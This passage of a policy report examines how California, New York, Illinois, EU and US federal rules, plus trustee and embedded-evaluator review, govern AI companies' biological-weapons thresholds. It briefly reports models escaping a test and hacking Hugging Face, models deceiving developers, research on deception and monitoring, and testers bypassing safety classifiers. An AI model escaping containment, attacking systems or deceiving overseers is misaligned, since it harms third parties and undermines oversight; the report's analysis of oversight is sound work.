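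The legislature let each company set its own threshold, strict or lax, as long as the company's framework describes it. The company must then follow what it wrote. If it doesn't, only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. At its revenue rate for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes, so the embarrassment of being sued would probably matter more than the money.

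This arrangement gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A prosecutor could show fairly easily that a company had broken a rule such as "we will apply these safeguards if beginners with the model score twice as high as beginners without it", but it would be much harder to show that a model "significantly" helps someone. A company can also avoid a violation by loosening the rule first, since the law allows changes if the company publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

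SB 53 is better suited to catching a company that quietly departs from its published rule. A company violates the law if it fails to comply with its framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. Outsiders would rarely discover such a departure, but staff might, and the law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

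Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Apart from models that deceive their developers, the definition covers only events that cause actual harm. It would probably not have covered the 11 months in which Anthropic's biological classifiers failed to run on its contractors' conversations, because nobody found any resulting harm.

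The law mostly doesn't cover specialised biology models, because it applies only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use. This excludes AlphaFold 3 and very probably Isomorphic's drug design system. A general model with extra training in biology, like GPT-Rosalind, is treated differently, because the law counts the computing power used for both the original model and the later training.

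An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030. The legislature dropped that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The legislature also raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million, which made no difference to the companies discussed here.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that replaced much of its text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The largest developers will have to publish frameworks and, in the words of Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026), "adhere to" them.

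The main difference is who can add to the rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write and enforce regulations. The department already supervises banks and insurers, which are used to officials asking how they reached a risk estimate. The department could conceivably ask for more detail about how a company tests its models against a biological threshold, depending on how far its powers under the Act extend.

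Illinois has gone further by requiring an annual audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a law signed in July under which large developers must publish a framework from January 2028 and hire an independent auditor. The auditor must understand the safety of advanced models, report whether the company has substantially complied with the law and explain each deviation. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to state officials.

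Such an audit should catch a company that skipped a biological test its framework required. It might not catch a bad test or an overly high threshold, because the auditor assesses the company's internal controls and whether it followed its own framework.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed.

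The code requires signatories to always assess four dangers, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model is a concern if it makes such weapons much easier to get or much more harmful. Because of the second condition, Google and OpenAI still have to consider whether a model helps experts make something new, even though Google's threshold and OpenAI's High level no longer single out that kind of help.

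Signatories divide each danger into tiers, which work much like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The second requirement resembles the promise Anthropic dropped in March 2025, to define the next safety level before its models reached it.

The code also requires qualified independent evaluators to test a model for these dangers. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if the company looked for suitable evaluators early enough and couldn't find any. The second exception could matter a good deal in biology, where few people have both the scientific knowledge and the experience with AI models.

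The European Commission's AI Office supervises these rules, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under the Act, it can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a serious danger, it can require stronger safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For Anthropic, 3% of annualized third-quarter revenue would be about $2 billion, some 2,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

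The European Commission still can't set a company's threshold. Its strongest powers are over the model, and only in the European market. But a company that wants to sell there has to satisfy an official who can disagree with its conclusion, and no American state has an official with that power.

### One change under each set of rules

These differences matter when a company changes its threshold, as Anthropic did for novel biological weapons on 26 May 2026. The table lists what each set of rules requires when a company makes such a change to a framework the rules cover.

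| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| What the company must provide | The new text and a justification, in public | Same | Same | The unredacted text and a record of how and why it changed, to the AI Office |
| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days |
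| Can an official reject the new threshold? | No | No | No | Not directly, but the Commission can restrict the model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |

Under California's SB 53, Anthropic would have had until 25 June to publish the new text and justify it. It published both at once, though the justification was a single clause. The law doesn't specify how detailed a justification must be or what evidence it needs, so the Attorney General would have had trouble arguing that this one was too short. New York and Illinois would have required nothing in May 2026. Under the European code, the AI Office should have received the new text by 2 June, but the Commission could not have fined anyone for another two months.

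In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's law, and it treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. The law requires a company to justify changes to the framework it publishes under that law. A company that keeps its most detailed thresholds in a voluntary policy may therefore be able to change them without having to justify the change to the state, unless the framework relies on the same wording.

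The case for California's approach is that officials don't yet know enough to set the thresholds themselves. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A threshold written into law in 2024 might have relied on a multiple-choice virology test that every leading model passed within a year. This is a good reason not to fix test scores in a statute, but a weaker reason to stop an official from questioning a company's score, because the official could use the newest tests too.

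In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. They want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also say the questions the state still has to settle include how detailed a framework must be, which may be the most important one for biological thresholds.

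### Pressure to strengthen the laws, and to override them

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed. In August 2026, the company asked California to strengthen the law after its own models escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The state has since passed two other laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes them as setting up a state-recognised system for auditing AI. They could give California a supply of approved auditors, but SB 53 as passed doesn't require developers to use one. A newer bill from the Attorney General and a state senator would go much further and slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

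In December 2025, however, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order can't overturn a state law. Congress or the courts would have to do that, and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues were still writing about how to implement SB 53.

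The US federal government has so far relied on a voluntary accord, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to check whether those controls work, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

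In early December the companies and the president's AI task force agreed that the companies would hire the auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the agreement "nonbinding".

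How much these auditors will matter for biology depends on standards that the companies hadn't yet adopted when they set the deadlines. An auditor checking "internal controls" would have had a good chance of finding the contractor problem at Anthropic, because a switched-off filter is a failure of control. The same auditor might not assess whether a model that saves a weapons team four years of work should count as dangerous.

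The federal government can stop a model without any law on thresholds, as it did in June 2026, when export controls imposed over cybersecurity concerns took Mythos 5 off the market. Anthropic's own thresholds did not decide the matter. Officials might do the same over biology, but companies can't plan around a power that the government uses only in an emergency, and the public would have no standard for judging its use.

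### The Trust's power to ask for a review

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers the company selects. The change came in version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which also requires Anthropic to brief the trustees regularly.

Risk Reports cover biological weapons, so the trustees could ask biosecurity specialists to examine why Anthropic thinks a model is below its threshold for novel weapons. The trustees could also reject a reviewer who seemed too close to the company. This would improve on the May 2025 decision about Opus 4, when Anthropic chose its own advisers and kept most of their reasoning private.

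The new power lets the trustees obtain an opinion but not reverse a decision. If the reviewers disagreed with Anthropic, the trustees' main recourse would be to replace directors, which is a drastic response to a dispute about one test. The trustees also need to know when to use the power, and people without a background in biology might not notice that a change of a few words in a threshold deserved a review.

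### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

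OpenAI followed in November by making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication.

None of the four specialises in biological weapons. METR is known for measuring how well models work on their own, and Apollo for studying whether they deceive people. Transluce and Goodfire develop ways of understanding what goes on inside a model. They could still help with biology indirectly, because even without knowing much virology, someone with an employee's access might notice that a biological test had been cut short or that a filter wasn't running.

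METR's first major product of this kind, the October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also has a narrow subject. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing the wrong aims was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but criticized the company's evidence. METR's agreement doesn't extend to the Risk Report's separate discussion of biological weapons, so the review isn't proof that outsiders have checked Anthropic's biological thresholds.

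### Who does examine biology

Outside reviewers who know the most about biology tend to have less access. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI before release, and Deloitte's specialists tested Opus 4 for Anthropic. The MCNAIR reviewers of Mythos 5.1 worked from published evidence.

Government testers come closest to having both expertise and access. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary agreements. In September 2025, OpenAI said the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had fixed some of those weaknesses in response. Anthropic said the same month that testers had found a general way around its classifiers, which led it to redesign part of the system.

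Those results show that an outsider can find faults a company has missed, but they concern the strength of safeguards that a company has already decided it needs. Governments also measure what models can do in biology, and an official who disagreed with a company's determination could tell the company. But neither institute was set up with the power to block a release, and the public usually learns about the disagreement only if one side publishes it.

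### Payment, redaction and publication

Illinois will require developers to hire their own auditors, and the companies that signed the White House accord will also hire theirs. An auditor that wants to keep its contract has a reason to be lenient with the company that hired it. Financial auditors have the same conflict, but they have detailed accounting standards and can be sued for ignoring them. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but these hardly exist yet for biological thresholds.

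Taxpayers fund the government institutes, so the institutes don't depend on AI companies for money. But this creates a political problem, since a government may want its country's AI companies to succeed. METR has had a policy of not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It still needs their permission to see anything important, and a company could refuse further access after a harsh report.

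Reviewers' careers also connect them to the companies. The contributors to *Trust but Verify* include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has since moved to Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, who has moved to OpenAI. Another contributor is now at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues disclose all of this. These moves don't make their conclusions wrong, but they show that few people know the subject well and that a reviewer is likely to have worked for a company under review or to want to.

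Control over publication probably matters more than payment, because a paid reviewer who can publish freely is more useful to the public than an unpaid one who has given up that right. METR's terms at Anthropic are good by that measure. How good OpenAI's terms are depends on how often it uses its right to redact and how long it delays publication. A six-week delay would do no harm to a study of last year's models, but a warning about a model due out next week could arrive too late to be useful.

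### The argument over secrecy

AI companies have a strong reason not to publish everything about their biological tests. A full account would include the tasks a weapon-maker finds hardest, the model's answers, and sometimes the wording that got past the safeguards. Someone planning an attack could use this information as a guide. California's law therefore lets companies redact what they must to protect public safety or national security.

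The same clause lets companies redact trade secrets. A company that sells biology models may consider its test tasks commercially valuable, particularly when they resemble work that drug companies pay for. SB 53 requires the company to describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the original for five years. But it doesn't have to send the original to anyone, so the Attorney General would usually need another reason for suspicion before asking to see it.

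Critics reply that companies can keep information from the public and still share it with some outsiders. Governments already employ scientists with security clearances who work on biological weapons defence and know more dangerous facts than most AI companies do. Under the European code, for example, officials get the unredacted framework, while the public may get only a summary.

METR's review is good evidence for the critics, even though it concerned a different danger. Anthropic showed METR examples that it had withheld from the public version of its report, and after reading them METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have judged the monitoring too favourably and could not have discovered the mistake from the text.

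The companies can fairly object that each new reader could leak something, and that an official's computer may be easier to break into than their own. These risks are a reason to keep the group small and to let reviewers work on the company's premises. They don't justify withholding facts that wouldn't help an attacker, such as when a company set its level of concern or how many people took part in a trial.
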